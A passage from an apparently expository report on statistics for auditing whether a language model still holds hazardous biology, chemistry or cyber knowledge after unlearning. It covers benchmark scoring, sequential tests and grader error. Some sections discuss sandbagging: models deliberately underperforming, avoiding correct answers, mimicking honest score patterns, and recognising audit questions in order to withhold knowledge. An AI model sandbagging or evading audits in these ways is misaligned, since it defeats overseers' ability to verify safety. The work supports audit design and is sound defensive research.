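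The questions test for dangerous knowledge indirectly, because publishing the dangerous facts would help attackers. They cover knowledge that precedes those facts, is closely related to them, or is one component of them. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. According to the paper, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps.

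The paper doesn't set a pass line. It says its unlearning method reduces accuracy to "near random", and it counts one model's biosecurity score of 30.9 percent as near random. By the correction for guessing, that model still answers about 8 percent of the questions without guessing, and it would probably fail an audit with a 30 percent limit on accuracy.

An outside auditor may also be unable to score the test in the same way. "The WMDP Benchmark" used the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and counted the most probable letter as its answer, so the model could not refuse. An auditor who sees only the model's text output has to ask for a letter and may get a refusal instead.

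### When ignorance scores more than 25 percent

A model can also beat chance without knowing the subject, by exploiting the way the options are written. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that language models are "surprisingly accurate" when they see only the options and no question. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, gives an example in which the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might use a shallow trick and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the missing question is about recycling, and answer that question.

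*Deep Ignorance* found that models could also answer some of WMDP's biology questions through shortcuts, and removed those questions to make a stricter set of 868. That is just enough for the five-point margin if the auditor uses every question.

Shortcuts hurt the developer of a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge. If they raise the model's expected score to 30 percent, it will fail the 860-question test about 95 percent of the time. The auditor can check for shortcuts by giving the model only the answer options, but the result is hard to interpret because a model may reconstruct the question and then answer it, which takes knowledge as well as test-taking skill. Subtracting the options-only score from the full score could therefore hide some of the knowledge the audit is meant to detect.

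Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model can do unaided, even after they are corrected for guessing. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same 670 problems with and without answer options, and concluded that the options inflated accuracy. It also found faulty answer keys in 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. Removing the faulty templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points when models computed the answers and by 2 to 6 points when they chose from options. Faulty keys lower a knowledgeable model's score, so an audit that uses them is more likely to pass a model that still has hazardous knowledge.

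### What a score below chance may mean

The simplest cause of a very low score is refusal. If refusals count as wrong, a model that refuses half the questions on a four-option test and guesses on the rest scores 12.5 percent on average. It would easily pass a one-sided test. The auditor should therefore count refusals separately. If the claim is that the knowledge is gone, the auditor should also use the two-sided test.

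Deliberate avoidance is another possible cause. Clinical psychologists detect faked memory loss in a similar way. A patient who really can't remember will score near chance on a forced-choice test, so one who scores significantly worse must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. A model that knew a tenth of the answers, avoided those and guessed on the rest would score 22.5 percent on a four-option test.

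*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether three small language models would score below chance when instructed to underperform. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, once normally and once under that instruction. The questions had ten options, so chance was 10 percent. None of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below chance, and the lowest score was 15.6 percent. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, followed it by favoring the middle letters, choosing E for 32 percent of its answers and F for 26 percent. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points.

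The two models that ignored the instruction could avoid correct answers when told exactly how. When asked to pick the option least likely to be correct, both scored well below chance in most subjects, and one scored 2.4 percent in economics. A score below chance can therefore reveal that a model is avoiding correct answers, but the lack of such a score is only weak evidence that it isn't. On a four-option test, a model that knew every answer but chose letters at random would average 25 percent, the same as a model that knew none.

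Cacioli suggests looking for unusual preferences among the answer letters instead. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), acknowledges that a sophisticated model could imitate both an honest score and an honest spread of letters. Another approach compares the model's answers, question by question, with those of many genuine models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), this check caught models that underperformed only on selected questions but largely missed those that did so across the whole test. Catching the second group required comparing the model's overall ability with an honest baseline.

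### Likeness to a reference model

Much of this trouble comes from assuming that a model without the knowledge would score 25 percent. Testing a reference model that never had the knowledge would measure that score directly, including any points gained through shortcuts. The strict definition of unlearning in *Position* already relies on such a model, one retrained without the forgotten data.

A lower score is not always better under this definition. A retrained model might still give partly correct answers by reasoning from what remains in its training data, and a model that refuses everything would differ sharply from it. Yoon and colleagues contrast TOFU, a benchmark that compares unlearned models with retrained ones, with WMDP, which has no retrained reference. They conclude that WMDP measures whether a capability has been suppressed but cannot show that the model is equivalent to a retrained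 one.

If the auditor compares only test scores, the arithmetic resembles the earlier case but requires more questions, because the auditor now has to estimate two accuracies. Showing that the audited model is less than five points more accurate than a reference model with equally little hazardous knowledge takes about 1,700 questions to each model, if the auditor treats the two sets of answers as independent.

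Researchers often want to compare whole distributions of outputs, not just average scores. They can use a two-sample test, which starts from the hypothesis that the outputs of the unlearned model and the reference model come from the same distribution. The tester measures the difference between the two sets of outputs, then repeatedly shuffles the labels that show which model produced which output and measures the difference again. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the original one, the tester rejects the hypothesis and declares that unlearning has failed.

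Two honestly trained models also differ, because changing the length of training or the number of examples processed at each step slightly changes the outputs. A sensitive test will detect this difference, and collecting more data only makes the false alarm more certain. Standard unlearning methods also can't reproduce a retrained model exactly unless they retrace the original training, according to recent work cited in *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026).

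One remedy is to allow some difference. Researchers commonly require that no outcome be more than e^ε times as probable under one model as under the other, where ε is the tolerance. At ε = 0 the distributions must be identical, and at ε = 0.1 a probability may differ by up to about 10.5 percent. The other remedy is a three-sample test, which adds the original model from before unlearning. The tester measures how far the audited model is from the original and from the retrained model, and fails the audited model only if it is significantly nearer to the original.

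### The 2026 kernel tests

Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) tried both remedies on small image classifiers in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and chose ten random images for it to forget. They then applied four simplified unlearning methods, and also retrained networks without the ten images, some for half as long and some with batches twice as large. For each method they produced 5,000 networks and divided them into ten groups of 500 to repeat each test ten times.

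The table gives the share of repetitions in which the test declared a failure. The column without a tolerance uses maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of the distance between two distributions.

| How the network was made | Two-sample test, no tolerance | Two-sample test, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the remaining images | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Removing the neurons most active on the forgotten images | 100% | 10% | 100% |
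| Weakening the connections most important to those images | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Training on the forgotten images with random labels | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Honest retraining, half as long | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Honest retraining, larger batches | 100% | 40% | 0% |

Without a tolerance, the two-sample test failed every network, including those that had never seen the ten images. Adding a tolerance arguably made the test worse. It then failed every network that had never seen the images but was trained for less time, and passed nine in ten of the networks made by removing neurons, which the three-sample test always placed closer to the original. The two-sample test was responding to differences in training unrelated to the forgotten images.

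The three-sample test passed all the honestly retrained networks, which is a clear improvement. But with only ten repetitions, zero failures are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 26 percent. Ribero and colleagues also warn against using the results to rank unlearning methods, because they implemented simplified versions of those methods.

For certification, the three-sample test has two weaknesses that more repetitions wouldn't fix. First, a model can pass while retaining hazardous knowledge, because it only has to be nearer to the retrained model than to the original. If the original scores 65 percent on a hazardous-knowledge test and the retrained model scores 25, a model that scores 44 is nearer to the retrained model but can still answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing. Second, the test starts from the hypothesis that unlearning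 worked, so with too little data almost any model would pass. An auditor could reverse the hypothesis, so that a model passes only if the evidence shows it is nearer to the retrained model, and add an absolute limit on how much hazardous knowledge it may retain.

Each sample in this experiment was a whole trained network rather than an answer, so the experiment tested unlearning methods, each applied thousands of times. The auditor of a deployed service has only one model. Comparing its answers with those of other models could show something about it, but the auditor would first need those other models.

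### Why outsiders rarely have a reference

To build a true reference, the auditor would need the developer's training data and enough computing power to repeat the training. Ribero notes that auditors often lack access to the training data.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) shows how much more an auditor can do with the developer's tools. The auditor repeatedly trains a model and has it unlearn a randomly chosen part of the data. The auditor then tries to guess which part that was from the finished model, its starting weights and the order in which it saw the data. If unlearning worked, the guesses should be little better than chance. The researchers calculate a minimum value for ε from the number of correct guesses. Methods with a mathematical guarantee had very small minimums, while those without one often had minimums above 50 or 60. An ε of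 50 gives no useful guarantee, because it lets probabilities differ by a factor of more than a billion billion. The researchers call this black-box access because their auditor doesn't look inside the algorithms, but an ordinary customer can't rerun a company's training.

An outside auditor could use an existing model trained on filtered data, such as one from *Deep Ignorance*. It would differ from the audited model in size, data and training, so a two-sample test would find a difference whether or not the audited model retained the hazardous knowledge. It could still help estimate how a model without that knowledge would score on the audit's questions. If the existing model had learned some of the knowledge despite the filtering, the pass line would be too lenient.

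### Positive controls

A model that *has* the knowledge is easier to find. The auditor needs one as a positive control, because a clean result means little if the questions wouldn't have drawn leaks from any model. Suppose a model with all the hazardous knowledge leaks on only one in a thousand of the audit's questions, perhaps because they are vague. It would pass under the (628, 2) plan 97.4 percent of the time. Testing the questions on the positive control before the audit would expose the problem.

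In *The WMDP Benchmark*, the small open model Zephyr-7B scored 65.5 percent on the biosecurity questions and 42.9 percent on the cybersecurity questions before unlearning. After the correction for guessing, it could answer 54 percent of the biosecurity questions and 24 percent of the cybersecurity questions. A score near chance after unlearning is therefore a much bigger change in biosecurity than in cybersecurity.

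Kaur describes the value of a test procedure with two elicitation rates. The rate q1 is the probability that the procedure draws out a leak if the model is unsafe, and q0 is the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio for n independent clean runs has the same form as before, with these rates in place of p1 and p0:

[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]ⁿ

The skilled tester's campaign described earlier has q1 = 0.90 and q0 = 0.10, so one clean campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.10/0.90, or one ninth. An auditor who started at even odds would put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10 percent after one clean campaign and about 1 percent after two.

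With q1 still at 0.90, q0 could rise to 0.85 if the leak criterion were so loose that ordinary textbook biology counted. One clean campaign would then multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, so the probability would fall only from 50 to 40 percent. Five clean campaigns would bring it to about 12 percent, which is still higher than after one clean campaign with the lower q0. Both procedures have a 90 percent success rate against unsafe models, so a report that gave only that number would make them look equally good.

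An auditor would have to measure both rates, which takes many runs. Suppose the campaign succeeds in nine of ten runs against the positive control and one of ten against an acceptable model. At 95 percent confidence for each rate, q1 (the rate against the positive control) could be as low as 61 percent and q0 (the rate against the acceptable model) as high as 39 percent. With those values, a clean campaign multiplies the odds by 0.65, hardly better than in the second example. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but almost none report how often their procedures succeed against these models.

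The measured q1 also depends on the choice of control. It may be too high if the control is the developer's own model from before unlearning. That model probably answers hazardous questions more freely than one in which the knowledge is still present but hard to reach, so a procedure that works on the first may fail on the second. A model trained to hide the knowledge would be a harder and more relevant control, and the auditor could make one from an open-weights model without the developer's help.

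### Errors in grading

Somebody, or more often another language model, has to decide whether each written answer is a leak. Two rates describe such a grader. Sensitivity is the probability that it flags a real leak, and specificity is the probability that it clears a harmless answer. With a true leak rate p, flags come from real leaks that the grader catches and from harmless answers that it misjudges:

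apparent leak rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If a model never leaks and the grader has 99 percent specificity, the first term is zero and the second is 1 percent, so the model's expected measured leak rate equals the rejectable rate. Under the (628, 2) plan, the model fails 95 percent of the time. For a leak-free model to have a 95 percent chance of passing, the grader can wrongly flag at most about 1.3 in a thousand harmless answers.

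Missed leaks favour the developer instead. If the grader raises no false alarms but catches only 80 percent of leaks, a model with a true leak rate of 1 percent has an apparent rate of 0.8 percent. The probability of two or fewer flags in 628 answers is then

0.992⁶²⁸ + 628 × 0.008 × 0.992⁶²⁷ + 196,878 × 0.008² × 0.992⁶²⁶ ≈ 0.122

The consumer's risk has risen from 5 percent to about 12 percent. Asking roughly 785 questions, while still allowing two flags, would bring it back to 5 percent.

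Correcting for false alarms takes far more questions. With 99 percent specificity and 80 percent sensitivity, the acceptable leak rate of 0.1 percent appears as 1.08 percent and the rejectable rate of 1 percent appears as 1.79 percent, so a tenfold difference shrinks to less than twofold. Telling the two apart with both risks at 5 percent takes about 3,000 questions, which would use up the auditor's whole budget, and a pass line of around 40 flags.

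Having experts check every flagged answer before it counts takes less work. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, they would have only about six harmless answers to clear in an audit of 628 questions. This check would not catch missed leaks, which are among the hundreds of unflagged answers.

To adjust for missed leaks, the auditor has to know the grader's sensitivity, and measuring it requires real leaks. The positive control can provide them, and experts can then count how many the grader catches. A reference model can provide harmless answers for measuring specificity. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 harmless answers with no false flags.

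## Theory of related answers and early stopping

The calculations so far treated every answer as independent evidence, but many audit questions are variants of one template, paraphrases or exact repeats. Answers to such questions tend to agree even when the model and its provider are hiding nothing, so the auditor has to work out how much less information they provide than independent answers would.

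### What a related question is worth

Survey statisticians met the same problem when they interviewed several people from one street. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies their correction, which goes back to Leslie Kish in 1965, to language models. It is called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in a family, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in answers that lies between families. When ρ is 0, answers within a family are no more alike than answers from different families, and when ρ is 1, they are all the same. The effective sample size is the total number of questions divided by the design effect, which gives the number of independent questions that would be about as informative.

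With families of ten questions and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 628 questions of the (628, 2) plan then provide about as much information as 330 independent questions, so the auditor needs about 1,190 to compensate. A correlation of 0.1 is substantial when leaks are rare. If the average leak rate is 1 percent and one question in a family has leaked, any other question in that family leaks with probability 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 11 percent.

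Measured correlations can be much higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name particular people, found a correlation of 0.258 among answers to the same prompt. With 20 answers per prompt, its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested 30 models on questions about industrial maintenance, generated from a set of rules at about 45 questions per rule. The correlation among answers to questions from the same rule averaged 0.896, so a test of about 5,000 questions was equivalent to one of about 130 independent questions. The margin of error on a score of 75 percent grew from 1.2 points to 7.5, and the three leading models could no longer be ranked.

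Not every test has this problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examined votes from Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, and found that correcting for repeated prompts changed almost nothing because visitors hardly ever sent the same prompt.

An auditor can't assume that ρ from another test applies. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) shows that ρ depends on what is being counted. In one experiment, the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A correlation measured on ordinary test scores may therefore be wrong for rare leaks. An audit that finds no leaks can't be used to estimate ρ, because every answer has the same result. The auditor has to measure ρ on a positive control or assume a cautious upper value.

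### Giving each family its own leak rate

The design effect corrects the variance of the leak count, but an audit depends on the probability of seeing two leaks or fewer, which can differ considerably between two distributions with the same variance. Kaur describes using the effective sample size in the binomial formula as a rough first approximation and recommends the beta-binomial model.

In that model, every family has its own leak rate, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Within a family, answers are independent at that family's rate. Two numbers fix the curve:

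a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, they are 0.09 and 8.91. Most families then leak almost never and a few leak often, which is what an auditor would expect if some knowledge survived in patches. The probability that a family of m questions produces no leaks is

[b/(a + b)] × [(b + 1)/(a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1)/(a + b + m − 1)]

The probability that a family of ten related questions produces no failures is 93.2 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for ten independent questions. The probability that thirty such families all produce no failures is 12 percent, so an auditor who asked 300 related questions and relied on the zero-failure plan would have a consumer's risk of 12 percent instead of 5 percent.

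The table applies the same model to the plan that allows two leaks, assuming that ρ is 0.1 at both leak rates.

| Questions and how they are related | Leaks allowed | Producer's risk (at 0.1%) | Consumer's risk (at 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 628, independent | 2 | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| 630, in families of ten | 2 | 6.8% | 12.0% |
| 1,190, in families of ten | 2 | 16.1% | 0.6% |
| 1,190, in families of ten | 4 | 4.0% | 3.7% |

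Both risks rise when the auditor ignores the families. An auditor who put 330 into the binomial formula and still allowed two leaks would get a consumer's risk of 36 percent, three times too high. A test of 1,190 questions is about the right length, but only if the auditor also raises the limit on leaks. With the old limit of two, the longer test would fail one in six models that leak at the acceptable rate.

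Kaur recommends that the certificate include both the exact Clopper-Pearson bound, computed from the questions actually asked, and a second bound that accounts for the question families. The exact bound can't use the effective sample size because that is usually not a whole number.

The beta curve is itself an assumption. *Efficient MAP Estimation of LLM Judgment Performance with Prior Transfer* (2025) counted how many models in a group judged each item correctly. The counts clustered near all right and near all wrong, whereas the binomial formula predicted a single peak in between. One beta-binomial can have peaks at both ends, but the paper mixes several to fit the data better. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) also fits mixtures of beta curves to small numbers of trials. An audit that finds two leaks has far too little data to choose between these shapes.

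It takes less effort to avoid the problem by drawing 628 families at random and asking one question from each, because the binomial calculation then holds unchanged. This requires writing more templates, but the tenth variant of a template adds very little information.

### One question asked a hundred times

Repeating one question is the extreme case, where the whole sample is a single family. The effective sample size of n answers from one family is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which never exceeds 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a hundred answers to one question are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and a million to no more than ten.

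Suppose a model's leak rate is 1 percent because it always answers one question in a hundred and never leaks on the rest. An auditor who asks a hundred random questions once each would miss the problem 37 percent of the time, while an auditor who asks one random question a hundred times would miss it 99 percent of the time. If the model instead leaks on every question in 1 percent of tries, both auditors would miss it 37 percent of the time. Since an auditor doesn't know which kind of model this is, asking a hundred different questions is the safer choice for estimating the leak rate over the hazard domain.

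Repeating the same question tests whether a patient user could get a leak by trying again. A hundred clean answers show, at 95 percent confidence, that the model leaks on that question less than 3 percent of the time at the settings tested. They don't show how often it leaks on related questions. The Claude 2 documentation that Kaur examined shows why both repeated and related questions matter. In one of the four flagged cases, the model misbehaved in about half of its sampled responses, so a single try could easily have missed it.

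*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) combines the two aims. Its method keeps a separate estimate, with its uncertainty, for each prompt on a fixed list, and these estimates determine which prompt to send again. This is an efficient way to learn about the list, but a list written from a few templates is still a poor sample of the domain.

*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), which studies audits of whether a model saw a test during training, uses a stricter counting rule. It counts all repeated answers to one item as one outcome, so the sample size is the number of separate source items. The paper also reports that a standard formula for choosing the sample size failed in all nine settings that had passed its validity checks, because the formula relied on a normal approximation that is poor for small samples. Simulating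 the actual test beforehand fixed this. An auditor could do the same with the beta-binomial model.

### A separate pass line for each subject

Surviving knowledge can also cluster by subject. Suppose one subject makes up a twentieth of the hazard domain, and the model leaks on 2 percent of the questions in that subject and on none elsewhere. The overall leak rate is 0.1 percent, so the model passes the (628, 2) plan 97 percent of the time, even though it leaks at twice the rejectable rate in that subject. If the auditor tests that subject separately with 628 questions and the same pass threshold, the model passes 0.03 percent of the time.

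Stratified sampling means dividing the domain in advance and sampling each part separately. It requires more questions, and running many tests raises the chance of a mistake. Which kind of mistake becomes more likely depends on the claim in the certificate.

If a single certificate requires the model to pass in all ten subjects, the consumer's risk needs no correction. A model with a bad subject is certified only if it passes the test for that subject, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The producer's risk rises, however, because the model has ten chances to fail. A model at the acceptable rate in every subject would fail at least one of ten (628, 2) tests 23 percent of the time. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which here limits the producer's risk to 0.5 percent per subject. That takes 913 questions per subject with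 four leaks allowed, or 9,130 in all.

If the certificate instead lists the subjects and clears each one separately, the overall consumer's risk grows with the number of subjects. A model at the rejectable rate in all ten subjects would be wrongly cleared in at least one 40 percent of the time. The correction lowers the consumer's risk to 0.5 percent per subject, which raises the number of clean answers needed in each subject from 299 to 528.

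Neither design fits within a budget of 3,000 questions. Three broad subjects would fit under a single certificate, with 773 questions and three allowed leaks per subject. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) compares pooled and stratified designs for measuring the difference between two systems. In a simplified case with J equal parts, keeping a separate guarantee for each part makes the overall margin of error at least √J times as wide and multiplies the required sample by roughly J. Hait therefore advises pooling unless somebody needs the separate results. A regulator worried about one dangerous subject does need them, because an average over the domain doesn't measure that subject on its own.

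Stratification only finds pockets of remaining capability that line up with the chosen strata. A model that had lost all its virology knowledge except one technique could comfortably pass the audit's virology test.

### Wald's sequential test

All these designs use more questions, so it is useful to stop as soon as the result is clear. Abraham Wald developed a way to do this for factory inspection during the Second World War. His sequential probability ratio test tracks how much more likely the answers so far are under the rejectable rate than under the acceptable rate.

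For p0 = 0.1 percent and p1 = 1 percent, a leak is ten times as likely at the rejectable rate, so it adds ln 10, or 2.303, to the score. A clean answer is slightly less likely at the rejectable rate, so it adds ln(0.99/0.999), or −0.00905. With both risks at 5 percent, the boundaries are ±ln(0.95/0.05), or ±2.944. The score starts at zero, and the auditor asks one question at a time until the score reaches a boundary, then passes the model at −2.944 or fails it at +2.944.

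A model with no leaks passes after 326 questions (2.944/0.00905, rounded up). One leak cancels about 254 clean answers (2.303/0.00905). Two leaks add 4.605 to the score, which is enough to fail the model unless at least 184 clean answers have lowered it.

| Leaks so far | Model fails if the latest leak came at or before question | Model passes at question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 326 |
| 1 | – | 581 |
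| 2 | 185 | 837 |
| 3 | 440 | 1,092 |

Wald's test takes an average of about 415 questions for a model at the acceptable rate and about 250 for one at the rejectable rate, while the fixed plan always takes 628. The zero-failure plan needs 299, but it fails a quarter of models at the acceptable rate. Wald's test can run past 628 questions, most often when the true rate is near 0.4 percent and the evidence from leaks and clean answers roughly cancels out. The ISO (2017) standard for sequential plans therefore includes curtailment values, which cap the sample size.

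Wald's boundaries are approximate, because a leak usually carries the score well past the failing line. Counting the possible paths directly gives a producer's risk of about 2.4 percent and a consumer's risk of 5.1 percent. *Formulas for the Group Sequential Sampling of Attributes* (Jones, 1952) gives a correction that, for rare leaks, amounts to adding a third of a leak to the failing threshold in the formulas. With this correction, the producer's risk here comes out at 2.3 percent.

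The test suits a single model better than the ready-made tables, which are meant for a continuing series of lots. BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* permits its use on an isolated lot if the lot is large and defects are rare. The standard also assumes that defects are statistically independent, so ten questions from one template would distort the score, as they do in a fixed plan.

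How many sessions a sequential test saves depends on the fixed-sample test it is compared with. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on certifying the reliability of AI agents, reports that Wald's test needs about 58 sessions to distinguish a success rate of 85 percent from one of 95 percent, while a fixed-sample test needs 184. The 184 comes from a general-purpose inequality that is looser than necessary, and an ordinary fixed-sample test designed for those two rates needs only about 90.

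### Why repeated looks break a fixed plan

An auditor using Wald's sequential test may check the results after every answer because the test's boundaries were built for it, but an auditor using a fixed plan may not. Suppose an auditor plans to ask 299 questions and allow no leaks, but sees one. The (473, 1) plan, which allows one leak in 473 questions, also has a consumer's risk of 5 percent, so the auditor continues to 473. After a second leak, the auditor could extend the audit again under the (628, 2) plan. Each extension gives a model that should fail another chance to pass, so the overall consumer's risk is higher than 5 percent.

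Each plan is sound when used alone, but using them in sequence gives a bad model three chances to pass. A model at the rejectable rate passes at 299 questions in 5.0 percent of audits, at 473 in another 2.6 percent and at 628 in another 1.8 percent, so the consumer's risk is 9.3 percent. Three more extensions of the same kind, ending at 1,049 questions, raise it to 12.8 percent, and with no limit on the extensions it would keep rising. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that somebody who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

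Stopping when the estimate has settled is no safer. In an audit of a hundred answers, a model that leaks 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of giving only clean answers, which would keep the estimated leak rate at zero throughout. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which describes a software package for ending evaluations early, acknowledges that this danger is greatest when testers are looking for a rare capability. By default, the package requires five times as much precision when the estimated success rate is below 1 percent. This delays stopping, but a regulator still couldn't calculate the consumer's risk from that requirement.

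### Betting against the null hypothesis

Newer methods let the auditor stop at any time, for any reason, without losing the error guarantee. They treat the audit as a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the capability remains, defined here as a leak rate of 1 percent or more. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets before each answer. The odds ensure that no bet makes money on average if the null hypothesis is true. The running total is an e-process.

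Under the null hypothesis, the game is fair or worse for the auditor, so the auditor is unlikely to win much. By Ville's inequality, the chance of multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor plays. An auditor who passes the model as soon as the total reaches 20 times the starting amount therefore has a consumer's risk of at most 5 percent.

Wald's score supplies one such bet. Each clean answer multiplies the money by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each leak divides it by ten. At a true leak rate of 1 percent, the expected multiplier is 0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. With no leaks, the total passes 20 after 332 answers. That is 33 more than the zero-failure plan requires, but the auditor can continue testing after a leak.

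The zero-failure plan is a bet of the same kind, with all the money staked on each answer being clean. Each clean answer multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so the total passes 20 after 299 clean answers. A single leak leaves the auditor with nothing to bet, so later answers can't help. An auditor can also divide the money between cautious and bold bets, or adjust the bets as answers arrive, as long as each bet is fixed before its answer is seen.

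Being able to stop at any time doesn't solve the problem of related questions. The bets are fair only if the next answer has at least a 1 percent chance of leaking, given everything seen so far. In the beta-binomial example, after nine clean answers from a family, the tenth leaks only 0.5 percent of the time, so the auditor's winnings from betting on it would not count as evidence. The auditor can fix this by betting once on each whole family, using beta-binomial probabilities. The total then reaches 20 after 48 clean families, or 480 questions.

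### Audits that choose the next question

Skilled testers look for weak spots and follow them up, which violates any plan that fixes its sampling scheme in advance. Zhou and colleagues used e-processes to work out what an auditor can prove by searching this way. They define a failure as any group of inputs that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which the system scores below a threshold. The auditor picks a group, draws a random case from it, sees the score, and then picks a group again.

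The audit runs two bets during the search. One is against the claim that no failing group exists, and the system fails the audit if this bet succeeds. The other is against the claim that the auditor's search will settle on a failing group within an agreed number of cases, and the system passes if this bet succeeds. The two claims can't both be true, so the procedure keeps its 5 percent error rate without a Bonferroni correction. However, Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of this kind can have more than a 5 percent chance of passing a system before the agreed number of cases, so early stopping mainly shortens audits that end in failure.

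The main simulation used difficult science questions and a simulated system with a weakness in chemistry. The threshold for a failing group was set at 5 percent of the questions. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it in 15 to 25 cases. Auditors who learned from earlier answers needed more cases, but did much better than auditors who fixed their sampling scheme in advance and often passed the flawed system.

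They then audited a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, above the 83 percent threshold, but agreement across the 28 categories ranged from 58 to 100 percent. The learning auditor was not given the categories, yet it still concentrated on those with low agreement. Its advantage over stratification is that nobody has to guess the boundaries of the pocket beforehand.

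A pass shows only that this particular search found no failing group. It becomes evidence about the whole system if the search would eventually find any failing group that exists. This condition is provably sufficient, but an auditor can't check it from the answers. The small samples that can expose a failure are also too small to certify a low leak rate. Twenty questions might be enough to expose a subject where the model answers freely, but a model that leaks 1 percent of the time gives twenty clean answers in 82 percent of attempts.

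### CELEUS and the cost of grading

A search for weak spots gives a biased estimate of average performance because it samples the worst areas most often. *CELEUS* (2026) corrects for this, so an evaluator can choose informative questions and still estimate an overall error rate. It uses a smaller, cheaper model to help predict how the main model will score on each question in a fixed pool. It then favours questions where that prediction seems least reliable, while giving every question a minimum chance of selection. When a graded answer differs from the prediction, the method divides the difference by the probability of having picked that question, which cancels the bias. An e-process turns the results into an interval that stays valid however often the evaluator checks them.

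The researchers stopped when the interval was five percentage points wide. They then compared the number of answers they had graded with the number needed by a plain e-process that picked questions at random.

| Test | Plain e-process | CELEUS without the smaller model or targeted selection | CELEUS | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 | 54% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 | 60% |
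| AG News (news topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 | 62% |

Much of the saving doesn't depend on adaptive selection. Picking questions uniformly without repeats, and using the fact that the pool is finite, saves 37 to 46 percent on its own. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also found that uniform sampling sometimes beats adaptive rules. If a rule gives some questions a tiny chance of selection, the correction for picking one of them is very large, so the evaluator has to bet cautiously to avoid going bankrupt.

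An earlier method, Cer-Eval, has no e-process and groups questions using the same answers it later uses to calculate its interval. In the paper's simulation, which was designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's nominal 95 percent intervals missed the true value 16.1 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for CELEUS.

CELEUS runs the audited model on the whole pool of questions first, then reduces how many answers need grading. This would help our auditor if experts otherwise had to read every answer, but the auditor would still have to ask all 3,000 questions. CELEUS also assumes that each question has one fixed score, which leaves out the randomness in a model's answers.

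Precision is a bigger obstacle, because an interval five points wide cannot distinguish 0.1 percent from 1 percent. To extend a result from the pool to the wider domain, CELEUS also adds a margin that depends only on the pool's size. At the paper's settings, a pool of 3,000 questions has a margin of 2.7 points on each side, even with every answer graded. Reducing the margin to half a point would take a pool of nearly 88,000. The auditor could avoid this margin by defining the hazard domain as the pool itself, but the certificate would then cover only the questions in the pool.

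### One decision behind every answer

Clustering corrections, pass lines for each subject and e-processes all describe the answers that reach the auditor. If the model answers other users differently, the bets can be fair without establishing how it behaves with those users. Kaur considers a model that works out it is being tested and adopts one policy for the whole audit. However many kinds of evidence the auditor then collects, they can reveal no more about the model than that policy does. In terms of the design effect, the audit has become one family with ρ = 1, so 3,000 answers have an effective sample size of one.

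## Theory of a model that recognises audit queries

Recognition can also be partial. A model might recognise most audit questions, or only one audit in ten. Recognition weakens an audit only if the model then withholds something it would have told an ordinary user, either by refusing or by giving a harmless answer.

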